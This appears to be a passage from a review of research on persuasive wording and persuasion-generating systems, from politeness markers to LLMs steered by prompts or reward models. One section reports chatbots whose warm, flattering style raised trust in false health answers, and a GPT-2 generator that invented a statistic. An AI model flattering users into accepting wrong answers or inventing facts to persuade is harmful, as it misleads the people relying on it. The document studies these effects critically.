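A reader can accept every fact in a charity appeal and still resent the request for money. Writers therefore also use courtesy, emotional words and appeals to right and wrong to affect how readers feel about the writer, the topic and the request.

### Saving face

The standard theory of politeness comes from Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, a person's public self-image. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A complaint threatens the hearer's positive face, while a request threatens negative face because it puts pressure on the hearer to act.

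Speakers can reduce either threat. Someone who needs a volunteer at a flu clinic might start with praise ("You were so good with the children last week"), which supports positive face, or make the request less of an imposition ("Could you possibly do an hour on Monday?"), which protects negative face. The theory predicts that speakers with less power over the hearer will be more polite.

Brown and Levinson first published their politeness theory in 1978, in *Universals in language usage*, after studying three unrelated languages. They presented it as universal, though other researchers have questioned whether it fits every culture.

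Politeness can conflict with clarity. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) describes newer mathematical models in which speakers weigh three aims: giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing both kind and honest. A patient who tells the nurse that the wait "wasn't the shortest" gives up some information to serve the other two aims.

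### Markers that readers find polite

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, turned politeness theory into a list of features that a program can find. They collected requests from discussions between Wikipedia editors and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Five people rated each of 10,957 requests, all exactly two sentences long and ending in a question. The raters imagined that a co-worker had emailed the request and moved a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". The researchers averaged the five scores after adjusting for how each person used the slider.

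The table gives results for some of the markers in Wikipedia requests. Politeness scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If a marker were unrelated to politeness, about 25% of the requests containing it would be in the most polite quarter.

| Marker | Example | Average score | In the most polite quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | I appreciate your help | 0.87 | 78% |
| Praise (deference) | Nice work | 0.78 | 70% |
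| "By the way" | By the way, where is it? | 0.63 | 58% |
| "Please" mid-sentence | Could you please check? | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could" or "would" | Could you check? | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | Sorry to bother you | 0.36 | 53% |
| Hedge | I suggest we wait | 0.14 | 28% |
| "Can" or "will" | Can you check? | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start | Please check this | −0.30 | 22% |
| "In fact" and similar | In fact, you did | −0.38 | 13% |

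"Please" tends to accompany an indirect request when it appears mid-sentence and to introduce a command when it starts the sentence. A program that only counts "please" would miss this difference. Hedges, which can work as polite softeners, were only weakly associated with politeness here.

The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter. It was right 83.8% of the time on Wikipedia and 78.2% on Stack Exchange. When three new people rated the same requests, their average matched the original label 86.7% and 80.9% of the time for the two sites, respectively. The classifier's accuracy fell to 67.5% when it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange.

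These figures apply only to clear cases, because the test left out the middle half of the requests. All five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite for only 8% and 3% of the Wikipedia requests in the two middle quarters. A program that labels every message in a real inbox will have to label many unclear cases like these.

The classifier predicts whether people find a request polite, not whether they grant it. The study comes closest to measuring success in its analysis of Wikipedia elections, in which editors choose administrators. Candidates who later won had written more polite requests than candidates who lost (average predicted politeness of 0.46 against 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1). Voters may have rewarded politeness, or polite editors may also have been better at the work. The winners became less polite after they were elected, as the theory predicts for people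 who gain power.

### Asking strangers for pizza

In *How to Ask for a Favor*, Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014) directly measured the success of requests on Random Acts of Pizza, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza. Everyone there asks for the same thing and offers nothing tangible in return, so differences in the size of the favour cannot explain why some requests succeed. The data cover 5,728 requests, of which 24.6% succeeded.

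The researchers tested all nineteen politeness features from their politeness classifier. After they adjusted for the writer's status, the timing and other properties of the text, only gratitude went with success. In a logistic regression, each coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of success by e^b:

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Has posted in the forum before | 1.34 | 3.82 |
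| Includes an image | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| Offers to return the favour or pass it on | 0.32 | 1.38 |
| Is 100 words longer | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Expresses gratitude | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Mentions work or unemployment more than most | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Mentions cravings, friends or parties more than most | −0.34 | 0.71 |

For a request with an average chance of success, adding gratitude would correspond to a rise from 24.6% to about 30%. Even this association is uncertain, because if none of the nineteen features mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 17% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁹) that at least one would reach the 1% significance level.

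In an example from Althoff and colleagues, a 50-word request about money and work has an estimated 19.4% chance of success. Adding 100 words, a picture, thanks and an offer to pass the kindness on raises this to 56.8%. Most of the increase comes from changes other than courtesy. Under their model, thanks alone would raise the chance to about 24%, and a picture alone to about 35%.

The example also treats a correlation as if it were an effect. Most of the pictures in a sample the researchers checked showed evidence, such as an empty fridge or a termination letter. Someone who has no such evidence can't get the same benefit by editing the request.

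Offers to pass the kindness on are at least partly sincere. Later, 9.9% of pizza recipients who made such an offer gave a pizza to somebody else, compared with 5.9% of all recipients.

Althoff and colleagues suggest that the other politeness markers did not help because requests on this forum hardly threaten anyone's face. People go there to read requests for pizza, and anyone who doesn't want to buy one can scroll past without refusing. Chen and Yang's later analysis of the forum also gave politeness a low weight.

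If this explanation is right, politeness should matter more when the two sides deal with each other directly. *And sympathy is what we need my friend* reports that polite requests improve the results of negotiations, which fits this prediction. But negotiation differs from a pizza forum in many other ways, including the chance to make a second offer. A better test would be to send the same request, with and without polite wording, to people who have to reply and people who can ignore it.

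### Commands and reactance

Negative face resembles the freedom that people defend when a command provokes reactance. "You must get a flu shot this week" openly threatens that freedom, and the meta-analyses described earlier found that such language modestly increases reactance. The politeness ratings suggest that starting a command with "please" does little to soften it. "Could you get a flu shot this week?" leaves the reader more room to refuse.

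The softer version is also a weaker demand, and a reader who takes "could" as a suggestion may delay acting on it. The useful outcome for a clinic is how many people turn up, since a message can annoy some readers and still increase attendance.

### Valence, arousal and emotionality

Psychologists commonly describe emotional words on two scales. Valence runs from negative to positive, and arousal runs from calm to excited:

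| | Low arousal | High arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive valence | peaceful | thrilled |
| Negative valence | gloomy | terrified |

A program that measures only valence will treat "gloomy" and "terrified" as similar, even though they differ in arousal. On ChangeMyView, winning replies used calmer words, meaning words lower in arousal.

The Evaluative Lexicon, one of the tools in Duerr and Gloor's review, adds a third property, emotionality, which is how far a word implies that an opinion rests on feeling. "Wonderful" and "perfect" are both very positive, but people rate "wonderful" at 6.98 out of 9 for emotionality and "perfect" at only 4.72. A reviewer can therefore make a review more emotional without making it more favourable.

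### Persuaders write more emotionally

Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, used this tool to test what people do when they want to persuade. In the first of five experiments, 1,285 people were asked to write a five-star review of a product such as a toaster. Some had to persuade readers to buy it, and the others only had to describe its good points. The persuaders' words averaged 5.48 for emotionality and the others' 5.38. The difference is small, and the analysis covers only the 61% of reviews whose rated adjectives were all positive.

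Three further experiments asked people to choose three to five adjectives. Persuaders would earn a dollar each time a later participant followed their recommendation:

| Task | Emotionality without the goal of persuading | Emotionality with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a novel | 4.71 | 5.06 |
| Warn people off a book | 3.84 | 4.45 |
| Recommend a restaurant | 3.97 | 4.17 |

The shift seems to take little deliberate effort. When recommending a novel, people made it even while trying to remember an eight-digit number.

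Persuaders also used emotional language for an unsuitable audience. In the restaurant experiment, some wrote for a group of scientists, mathematicians and economic analysts, whom people in a separate test had expected to prefer rational appeals. These persuaders still averaged 4.18 for emotionality, almost the same as those who knew nothing about their audience.

The five experiments support the claim that people who intend to persuade choose more emotional words. None of them measured whether those words changed a reader's mind. Duerr and Gloor cite the work for a relationship between emotions and persuasion, which someone building a text generator could easily misread to mean that emotional words persuade.

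That finding shows a problem with labels like those on the Yahoo News comments, where a comment could be labeled persuasive just because its writer was trying to persuade. A program trained on such labels would learn to imitate people who try to persuade, including their mistakes.

### When emotional wording works on readers

Evidence about individual emotional words is scarce. In 2012, *Is a Mean Machine Better than a Dependable Drive?* noted that persuasion researchers had focused on whole messages. Its authors knew of no study of how much individual emotion words help change attitudes.

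Research on whole messages suggests that the effect of emotional appeals depends on the audience. Rocklage and colleagues cite experiments in which fear made messages more persuasive, as well as Fabrigar and Petty's (1999) finding that rational appeals work better on people whose attitudes rest mainly on beliefs. Haddock and colleagues (2008) found that emotional appeals can backfire with people who prefer factual information. A leaflet describing a child struggling to breathe might therefore persuade one parent to arrange a flu shot but make another distrust the leaflet.

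Emotional language may work well in charity appeals. Dambanemuya and colleagues describe a study by Rhue and Robert which found that emotion can help charitable campaigns raise money. On the pizza forum, however, neither strongly positive nor strongly negative wording had a significant association with success after adjustment. The estimate for positive wording was 0.14, with a standard error of 0.08, so the data can't rule out an association as large as the one for gratitude. The measure was also one of valence, so it would not distinguish a calm account of a lost job from a frantic one.

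*An inclusive real world investigation of persuasion in language and verbal behavior* looked at online debates in which users marked the messages that changed their views. Positive emotionality, negative emotionality and structural complexity were the three broad dimensions related to success. The individual features that mattered most included word count, variety of vocabulary and analytical language. These are correlations, and message length could account for some of them.

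Wording can also affect emotion without emotional vocabulary. *And sympathy is what we need my friend* describes three experiments on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that compared noun and verb forms in policy descriptions. The noun forms increased support for conciliatory policies, and reduced anger accounted for part of the effect. Scoring words one at a time with a rating database would probably not detect this, since the noun and the verb can have nearly the same meaning.

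### Moral appeals

Duerr and Gloor list "appealing to morality" among the determinants that offer the reader a benefit. Their example is a warning that a judge would sentence the reader because stealing is not okay. This warning mixes a moral appeal with a threat of punishment, and a reader who obeys it might care only about the punishment.

*Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (Luttrell, Phillip-Muller and Petty, 2019), one of the sources they cite for this entry, reports a more conditional result than the list suggests. Its two studies tested whether moral arguments work better on people who already see an issue in moral terms. Luttrell describes one of them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Hundreds of people who supported legalising marijuana read one of two essays against it, chosen at random. The moral essay argued that legalisation would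 unfairly harm marginalised groups and create exploitative industries. The practical one argued that it would be expensive and hard to regulate.

The more strongly people saw legalisation as a moral issue, the less the practical essay persuaded them. The moral essay worked better for these people, but for those who had no moral reasons for their opinion, it was no better than the practical one and sometimes worse. A second study, with essays against recycling, found the same pattern.

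The two essays were about equally compelling on average, so overall strength does not explain the result. But they made different arguments, so the study compares kinds of reasons and does not show what would happen if a writer kept the practical essay and added words like "immoral". Researchers also cannot assign moral reasons at random, just as they cannot assign personality. An exploratory analysis found that the pattern varied with political orientation.

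Moral appeals can also change how readers think about an issue, not only which side they take. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* reports three experiments, with 4,756 people in total, on messages opposing technologies such as crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral and non-moral messages both persuaded people. The moral messages also made people more likely to see the issue as a matter of right and wrong and less willing to compromise, while the non-moral ones made them see it less in moral terms.

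Together, these results suggest that a campaign using a moral message may struggle to negotiate later, because the supporters it wins may reject a practical compromise. According to Luttrell and colleagues' findings, those supporters would also be harder to win back with practical arguments, though perhaps easier to reach with moral ones.

### Friendly chatbots and false answers

Chatbots can combine praise, emotional words and a conversational tone in a single reply. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false health information. Each of the 477 participants sent one question to what they believed was a new AI health assistant, which gave a wrong answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users,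 but verification tools help, researchers find*).

In one experiment, people found information from a chatbot more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the style suppressing a common assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The experiment measured trust in the answer, so it does not show how many people would act on that answer.

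The researchers also gave some participants a way to verify the answer. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust, but clicking a button to check the information did. Some people had to click before continuing, while others could choose whether to. Where clicking was optional, part of the difference may be because people who were more sceptical chose to check.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) examined both the answers people chose and the trust they reported. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. One version was neutral, and the other gave the same answers with emojis and emotional words, opening with "Amazing question!" and closing with a friendly offer to continue. Participants could search the web or use other chatbots.

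| Outcome | Coefficient for the warm version | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the chatbot was wrong | 0.72 | 0.030 |
| Agreement when the chatbot was right | 0.66 | 0.057 |
| Agreement on all questions | 0.47 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.347 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). But the estimate for right answers is almost the same and just misses the usual threshold for significance. The results give little reason to think that warmth increases agreement more for wrong answers than for right ones. It may make people slightly more likely to agree in general, although the combined estimate is not significant either.

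Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out harm. The lack of a significant effect may be partly because each question had three wrong options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Warmth also didn't significantly change whether people checked other sources. That depended much more on the person, as 82 participants visited non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

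People already found the neutral chatbot fairly friendly, rating its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm version, so the experiment may understate the difference between a warm chatbot and a cold one. The experiment also changed praise, emojis, emotional words and the closing offer together, so any real effect could come from just one of them.

Earlier findings on chatbot personality also conflict. Yazan and colleagues describe one study in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, and another in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

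## Generators that chose wording by rule or from examples

Before prompting became common around 2020, programmers who wanted a system to write in a particular tone, such as a warmer or more emotional one, had to write rules for it or train a model on examples. Most tests of these systems covered only the text they produced. Researchers also ran experiments on readers with two systems, one that recommended houses and one that urged smokers to quit.

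### Recommending a house

Carenini and Moore's Generator of Evaluative Arguments writes a short recommendation of a house for a particular reader. *Tailoring Evaluative Arguments to User's Preferences* (Carenini and Moore, 1999) describes the basic method, in which the program chooses the content, orders it and then chooses the words.

The program relies on a numerical model of what the reader wants, which comes from a questionnaire. Each aspect of a house has a weight *w* for how much the reader cares about it, and the weights add up to 1. Each aspect also has a value *v*, from 0 to 1, for how much the reader would like what this house offers. The value of the whole house is the weighted sum:

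v(house) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

To decide which aspects to mention, the program scores how compelling each one is. Carenini and Moore, in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Argument Conciseness on Argument Effectiveness*, define the score as:

compellingness = w × max(v, 1 − v)

Taking the larger of v and 1 − v means that a serious drawback can score as high as a strong attraction. The program mentions an aspect only if its score is above μ + kσ, where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and *k* is a number the designer sets. Here is an invented house with k = −0.3, which puts the threshold at about 0.18:

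| Aspect | Weight | Value | Compellingness | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to work | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | yes |
| Traffic | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.225 | yes |
| View | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | yes |
| Porch | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | no |

Raising k to 1 would raise the threshold to about 0.32, leaving only the distance to work.

The program then puts the recommendation first, followed by the strongest point in its favour, any drawbacks, and the remaining good points. Drawbacks get less detail than good points. Finally, it chooses adjectives to match the values and connectives to match the direction of each point. For the invented house, the result might be:

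> This house is a good choice. It is conveniently close to work, although the traffic is heavy. It also has a beautiful view.

The program uses "although" because the traffic counts against the house. It also adapts the text to the reader. In a published example, it recommends one house to two people. The first person's text begins with the location and calls the quality "good". The second person's text begins with the quality, calls it "excellent" and mentions the Victorian architecture. It also describes the house as "somewhat far from the park", where the downtoner "somewhat" helps the recommendation by softening a drawback.

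The program mentions drawbacks and offsets them with advantages, but it does not rebut them. O'Keefe's meta-analysis of two-sided messages suggests that this could make the text less persuasive than leaving the drawbacks out, although a buyer who can see the traffic on a map may not trust an advert that ignores it.

### Did the tailored arguments persuade?

In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of User Tailoring*, Carenini and Moore (2001) tested the program on thirty people. Each person picked four favourite houses from a database, and the software created another house to suit that person's preferences. Ten people read an argument tailored to them, ten read an argument for a default reader who cares equally about everything, and ten were told only that the house had come on the market. All thirty could see the house's details in graphics.

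People then rated the houses from "bad choice" to "good choice" on a nine-point scale. The main measure was how many standard deviations the new house's rating was above the average for that person's list. Someone who gave the new house 7 on a list with ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 5 would score about 0.2.

The average score was 0.88 with the tailored argument, and 0.33 and 0.25 in the other two groups. The tailored argument did significantly better than the default argument (p = 0.04) and no argument (p = 0.03), while the default argument did no better than no argument. Other measures, such as people's confidence in their selections, did not differ significantly.

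Each group had ten people, so this is weak evidence, and Carenini and Moore later became more cautious about it. In the abstract of *Generating and evaluating evaluative arguments* (2006), they describe the benefit of tailoring as "only marginally confirmed", but add that other researchers had since found further support.

Their evidence for brevity was stronger. In the conciseness experiment, also with thirty people, a tailored argument with about 10 of the 19 available pieces of evidence did significantly better than one with about 16. The extra pieces in the longer argument mattered least to the reader, so they may have weakened it. That could explain why the result seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades better when it makes more claims.

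Both experiments tested persuasion by measuring readers' opinions of a house, but they did not isolate the effect of wording, because tailoring changed the choice of facts, their order and the adjectives together.

### The stop-smoking letters

Researchers in Aberdeen, Scotland, ran a much larger test of STOP, a program they built to write letters to smokers. *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System* (Reiter, Robertson and colleagues) describes the trial from the designers' side. *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001) reports the medical results.

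Smokers filled in a four-page questionnaire about their habits, reasons for smoking and plans to quit. The program sorted them into seven categories, according to whether they intended to quit and whether their dislikes about smoking outweighed their likes. The category determined the main sections of the letter. For example, people who planned to quit within a month got practical advice, while those with no plans to quit got more about motivation or confidence. Individual answers determined the details. One woman who smoked to cope with stress and feared gaining weight got a paragraph on each, and a reminder that she had once stopped for more than a month.

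The researchers randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter, or only a note thanking them for taking part. They produced the standard letter by running a blank questionnaire through the same program and tidying the result by hand, so the trial compared tailored with untailored text rather than computer-written with human-written text. Six months later, they asked people whether they had quit and tested the saliva of those who said yes.

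| | Tailored letter | Standard letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 857 | 846 | 850 |
| Confirmed as having quit | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Same, among lighter smokers | 4.3% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Remembered getting a letter about quitting | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Kept the letter | 29% | 19% | – |

The tailored letter was more memorable than the standard letter but no more effective. The quit rate was 0.9 percentage points lower with the tailored letter, but the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 1.0, so tailoring could have helped slightly or done some harm. It is also uncertain whether the standard letter worked better than no letter. After adjustment for differences between the groups, people who got the standard letter were 66% more likely to quit than people who got none, but the interval runs from −4% to 186%.

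The researchers had planned the study assuming that 8% of the control group would quit. The actual figure was about a third of that, which left too few quitters to detect modest differences between the letters. Among heavy smokers who failed to quit, those who had received a tailored letter were more likely to have moved closer to trying than those who had received none. This was one of several subgroup results, and an intention to quit is less valuable than quitting.

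Reiter and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the failure. A letter from the doctor might work mainly because it comes from the doctor. Tailoring might require more knowledge than a multiple-choice form provides; one single mother, for instance, had started smoking again because of the stress of a child's tantrum. The tailoring rules might have been bad, or the trial might have been too small to detect an effect that existed only in some groups.

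Some evidence suggests that the program's rules were bad. They followed a theory that people need practical advice only once they are ready to quit, so only about a third of the tailored letters included such advice. Every standard letter included it, and the most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they lacked it. One recipient found the letter patronising and wrote that smoking had damaged "my physical health – not my intelligence!", while another carried it everywhere and read it when tempted to smoke.

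The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, which helps explain why so few researchers ran similar ones. Other tests in the same project suggested that older people preferred a more formal style than younger people did, but the tests were too small to establish this. The trial cannot show whether formality, or any other feature of wording, affected quitting. The team later wrote about the project in *Lessons from a failure*, partly to argue that AI researchers should publish negative results more often.

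### Settings for hedges and amplifiers

A system that recommends houses or urges smokers to quit needs a lot of knowledge about its subject, but its method of choosing words is easier to reuse in other systems. Gatt and Krahmer note that researchers often study such late steps separately from any application, because different systems can share the solutions. For example, a rule that adds "I think" works equally well in advice about houses and advice about smoking.

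In 2007, François Mairesse and Marilyn Walker presented PERSONAGE, a program that recommends and compares restaurants. It has dozens of adjustable settings, including how much it says, how positive it is, and whether it adds hedges, emphatic words, exclamation marks or tag questions. They took many of the settings from psychological research on how personality affects language. The program hedges more when imitating an introvert and uses more emphatic words when imitating an extravert.

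A simplified version with two settings shows how this works. Suppose the program has the sentence "The clinic is quiet on Mondays." If hedges are on, it puts "I think" in front. If amplifiers are on, it puts "very" before the adjective:

| Hedges | Amplifiers | Sentence | Hedges per 100 words | Amplifiers per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | The clinic is quiet on Mondays. | 0 | 0 |
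| on | off | I think the clinic is quiet on Mondays. | 12.5 | 0 |
| off | on | The clinic is very quiet on Mondays. | 0 | 14.3 |
| on | on | I think the clinic is very quiet on Mondays. | 11.1 | 11.1 |

The last sentence expresses weak commitment to a strong claim, which differs from the plain statement in the first, so the two settings do not cancel out.

Even these two rules need some grammar. "Very" fits before "quiet" but not before "shut", and putting "I think" in front of a question would produce nonsense. PERSONAGE avoids many such errors by adding words to a grammatical representation of the sentence before producing the final text. This representation also specifies the function of each added word, so the program does not have to tell the two uses of "so" apart afterwards.

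Mairesse and Walker tested the program by asking people to judge the personality its sentences conveyed. They compared two methods. One used settings from the psychological research, and the other generated many versions and used a model trained on earlier judgements to select among them. Both reliably varied how extraverted the sentences sounded. The judges did not have to choose a restaurant, so the result does not show whether the sentences were persuasive. The settings also varied together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of hedges.

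A persuasive version would need a way to choose which claims to hedge. Carenini and Moore's program already labels each point as favourable or unfavourable, so a designer could combine the two systems and allow downtoners only on the unfavourable points.

### Changing the emotional slant

Valentino, a tool that Marco Guerini, Carlo Strapparava and Oliviero Stock presented in 2008, works on finished texts. It makes them more positive or more negative by replacing words, and by adding or removing modifiers. To find replacements, it uses lists of related words ordered from negative to positive. An invented example starts with "The clinic has good nurses and a long wait":

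| Slant | Result |
|---|---|
| More positive | The clinic has superb nurses and a longish wait. |
| More negative | The clinic has passable nurses and a terribly long wait. |

Valentino keeps a text's topic and sentence structure but changes its claim. A good nurse is not necessarily a superb one, so a company that used the tool on its adverts would need someone to check that the new versions were still true.

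Guerini and colleagues showed that the tool changed the text, but they did not show that it changed anyone's opinion. Mary Gardiner and Mark Dras (2012) later tested the simpler question of whether readers notice the slant. They pointed out that human judges in earlier work had often disagreed about whether a text had moved in the intended direction. When they restricted the task to substituting single words, readers consistently perceived a change in sentiment. Readers have to perceive this change if the slant is supposed to work through their feelings, but they can notice that a review has become more glowing and trust it less.

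### Rhyme and alliteration

Feature lists usually ignore how a sentence sounds, although advertisers have long used rhyme to make slogans memorable. Guerini, Özbal and Strapparava (2015), in *Echoes of Persuasion*, looked for sound patterns in four collections of paired sentences:

| Collection | Pairs | "Persuasive" sentence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speeches | 2,600 | came just before applause or another reaction | nearby sentence in the same speech |
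| Films | 2,198 | memorable quote | another line by the same character |
| Slogans | 1,533 | advertising slogan | similar sentence from the *New York Times* |
| Twitter | 11,019 | more retweets | same user, same link |

A program converted each sentence into its sounds and scored it for rhyme, alliteration, plosives (sounds such as "p" and "t") and homogeneity, which measures how often sounds recur anywhere in the sentence:

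homogeneity = 1 − (number of different sounds ÷ total number of sounds)

"Fight flu first" has ten sounds, seven of them different, so its homogeneity is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3.

Because a few sounds recur in any sentence by chance, Guerini and colleagues also counted how many sentences were as heavily patterned as an average tongue twister. By this standard, 5.5% of slogans had strong rhyme, compared with 0.5% of the news sentences. The figures for film quotes were 4.1% and 1.8%, and those for tweets 1.2% and 0.6%. Alliteration followed the same pattern, but plosives were less common in slogans than in news sentences.

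A classifier given only the four sound scores picked the "persuasive" sentence in 56% to 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the scores to a model that already used words and short phrases raised its accuracy from 82.6% to 88.3% on slogans and from 69.4% to 72.2% on film quotes. The improvement on speeches was negligible.

Guerini and colleagues conclude that sound patterns play a positive role in persuasion, but their data support a narrower claim. The slogan test, which produced the largest differences, compares advertising with journalism, so it shows that copywriters like rhyme but not whether rhyming slogans sell more. Retweets and memorable film lines indicate attention more than agreement. Length may also explain part of the Twitter result, since the more successful tweets were slightly longer. English has only about forty distinct sounds, so a longer sentence must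 repeat more of them and tends to score higher for homogeneity.

The study did not generate text, but it adapted its scores from a program that Özbal and colleagues built in 2013, which used similar measures to generate creative sentences such as slogans. A designer could therefore ask for more alliteration almost as easily as for more hedges, but the evidence that alliteration would change a reader's mind is no better than the evidence for hedges.

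### Learning strategy, content and style

Writing rules for every feature becomes impractical as the number of topics grows. By the late 2010s, researchers were increasingly training models on human examples, but they often still treated choosing content, ordering it and phrasing it as separate steps.

Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) began by asking 26 experts to assemble short arguments on ten topics from ready-made statements, using a strategy based on either reasoning or emotion. Experts with the same strategy agreed significantly more on which statements to use. The order of the statements was much the same under both strategies, which suggests that a rhetorical strategy depends more on selecting points than on arranging them.

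In 2019, Roxanne El Baff and colleagues trained a model on such arguments. It treated whole statements the way an ordinary language model treats words. It first chose a sequence of statement types, then filled it with statements on the topic. The model could imitate the experts' choices to some extent. Neither study measured whether the finished arguments persuaded anyone.

Xinyu Hua and Lu Wang (2019) built a model that writes its own sentences, including replies to posts on ChangeMyView. For each sentence, a planner selects key phrases to cover and a style, and a second component writes the sentence. In their argument task, the style distinguishes sentences such as claims from those that support them. Human judges found the text more fluent and correct than text from versions of the system that ignored style. The original posters never saw the replies, so Hua and Wang could not measure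 whether the replies changed their views.

Politeness transfer is a narrower task, in which a program makes a sentence more polite without changing its meaning. Aman Madaan and colleagues (2020) trained a model for this on a collection of 1.39 million sentences, mostly from the emails of the energy company Enron, which a classifier had automatically labelled for politeness. The model works in two steps. It marks the places where the wording should change or where a polite phrase would fit, then fills them in:

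> Send me the form by Friday.
>
> [polite phrase] send me the form by Friday.
>
> Could you please send me the form by Friday?

(This example is invented.) Separating the steps helps protect the content, since the second step need not change "the form" or "Friday". Human judges rated the system higher than earlier ones for grammar, preserving the meaning and achieving the intended style.

Again, nobody checked whether the recipients of the rewritten requests were more likely to comply. On the pizza forum, gratitude was the only one of nineteen politeness features associated with success, which gives little reason to assume that they were. Training data labelled by an automatic classifier also contains the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier treats every "please" as polite, the model may learn to turn a request into a command that starts with "please", which people tend to find impolite.

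### Convincingness as a training signal

In *Audience-Centric Natural Language Generation via Style Infusion*, Moorjani, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on readers' judgements. The judgements came from Habernal and Gurevych's dataset, where crowd workers had picked the more convincing argument in each pair.

The researchers first trained a judge model to predict the workers' choices. It was right 89% of the time, and 87% of the time on two topics that were not in its training data. They then used it to find more examples in a collection of over 300,000 news articles. They compared sentences from the articles with similar sentences from the debates, and kept a news sentence if the model predicted that workers would choose it over at least one of the debate sentences.

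Finally, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with two aims. One was to imitate the arguments that had won, and the other was to write text that the judge liked. The quantity that training tries to minimise combines the two:

L = C × L_judge + (1 − C) × L_imitate, where C = β(1 − α)

L_imitate is large when the model is unlikely to write the winning argument, and L_judge reflects the judge's verdict on the model's own text. α is how strongly the judge prefers the winning argument to the losing one, and β caps the judge's influence. With β = 0.5, a clear winner (α = 0.9) gives C = 0.05, so the model mostly imitates it. A doubtful winner (α = 0.6) gives C = 0.20. The reasoning is that a weak example is not worth copying closely, but the formula also gives the judge most influence on the pairs it is least able to tell apart.

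To evaluate the results, Moorjani and colleagues worked out which linguistic features went with convincing arguments and checked whether the model's text had moved in the same direction:

| Model | Agreement with the features of convincing arguments |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 29.5% |
| GPT-2 trained only to imitate, with the extra examples | 44.0% |
| Best model trained with the judge | 50.2% |

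They also checked that the output stayed on topic by automatically measuring its similarity to human-written text. No readers rated the output, so the experiment shows that the judge's feedback changed the model's style, but not whether it made the model more persuasive.

The features are a questionable target. Misspelled words, for example, were associated with convincing arguments, presumably because of who wrote the arguments or what they were about, and a generator would gain nothing by adding mistakes. Moorjani and colleagues also report that longer arguments did worse, whereas Potash and colleagues had found that ranking arguments from the same source by length matched the crowd's ranking fairly well. Because the two analyses conflict on the effect of length, a high score for matching such features is weak evidence of how readers would respond.

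The judge was also not trained to favour true statements, because the crowd workers were told not to consider whether a claim was true. In one sample, the trained model generated an argument against plastic bottles, which included the claim that producing plastic takes up to 47 million gallons of oil a year. The figure makes the argument sound better informed, but the training included no check on its accuracy. Moorjani and colleagues acknowledge that their system can invent content, and they withheld the trained model because people could use it to spread misinformation.

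Giving the judge too much influence made the writing worse. When the judge's score had nine times the weight of imitation, the model generated an argument that schools should teach physical education "because it's a good thing". With the weights reversed, its argument was that physical education helps children develop good habits and work as a team.

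## Large language models told or trained to persuade

GPT-2 needed training on winning arguments before it could produce similar ones. Later models write persuasive messages on request, so a designer can often change the wording by changing the instructions. Other methods alter the model itself, or generate many drafts and keep the best.

### Ways of steering a model

The simplest method is to name a feature in the prompt, for example by asking for the flu message again "with two more hedges and nothing else changed". But unlike PERSONAGE, a language model has no separate setting for hedges, so it may also drop a reason or soften a fact.

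A prompt that specifies only a persuasive strategy can also affect linguistic features it doesn't mention, because the wording is left to the model. For example, *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) compared prompts for emotional and rational persuasion and found that emotional prompts can make a model's language more cognitively complex.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples. A model fine-tuned on conversations that changed people's minds learns to imitate them. It also learns whatever else those conversations have in common, such as topics on which people are easy to persuade.

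Another method adds a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The first model writes several drafts, and the program sends the one with the highest prediction:

reply sent = the draft y that maximises r(h, y)

Here h is the conversation so far, and r is the predicted effect on the persuadee. This method doesn't change the writing model, so it can only choose among replies the model would have written anyway.

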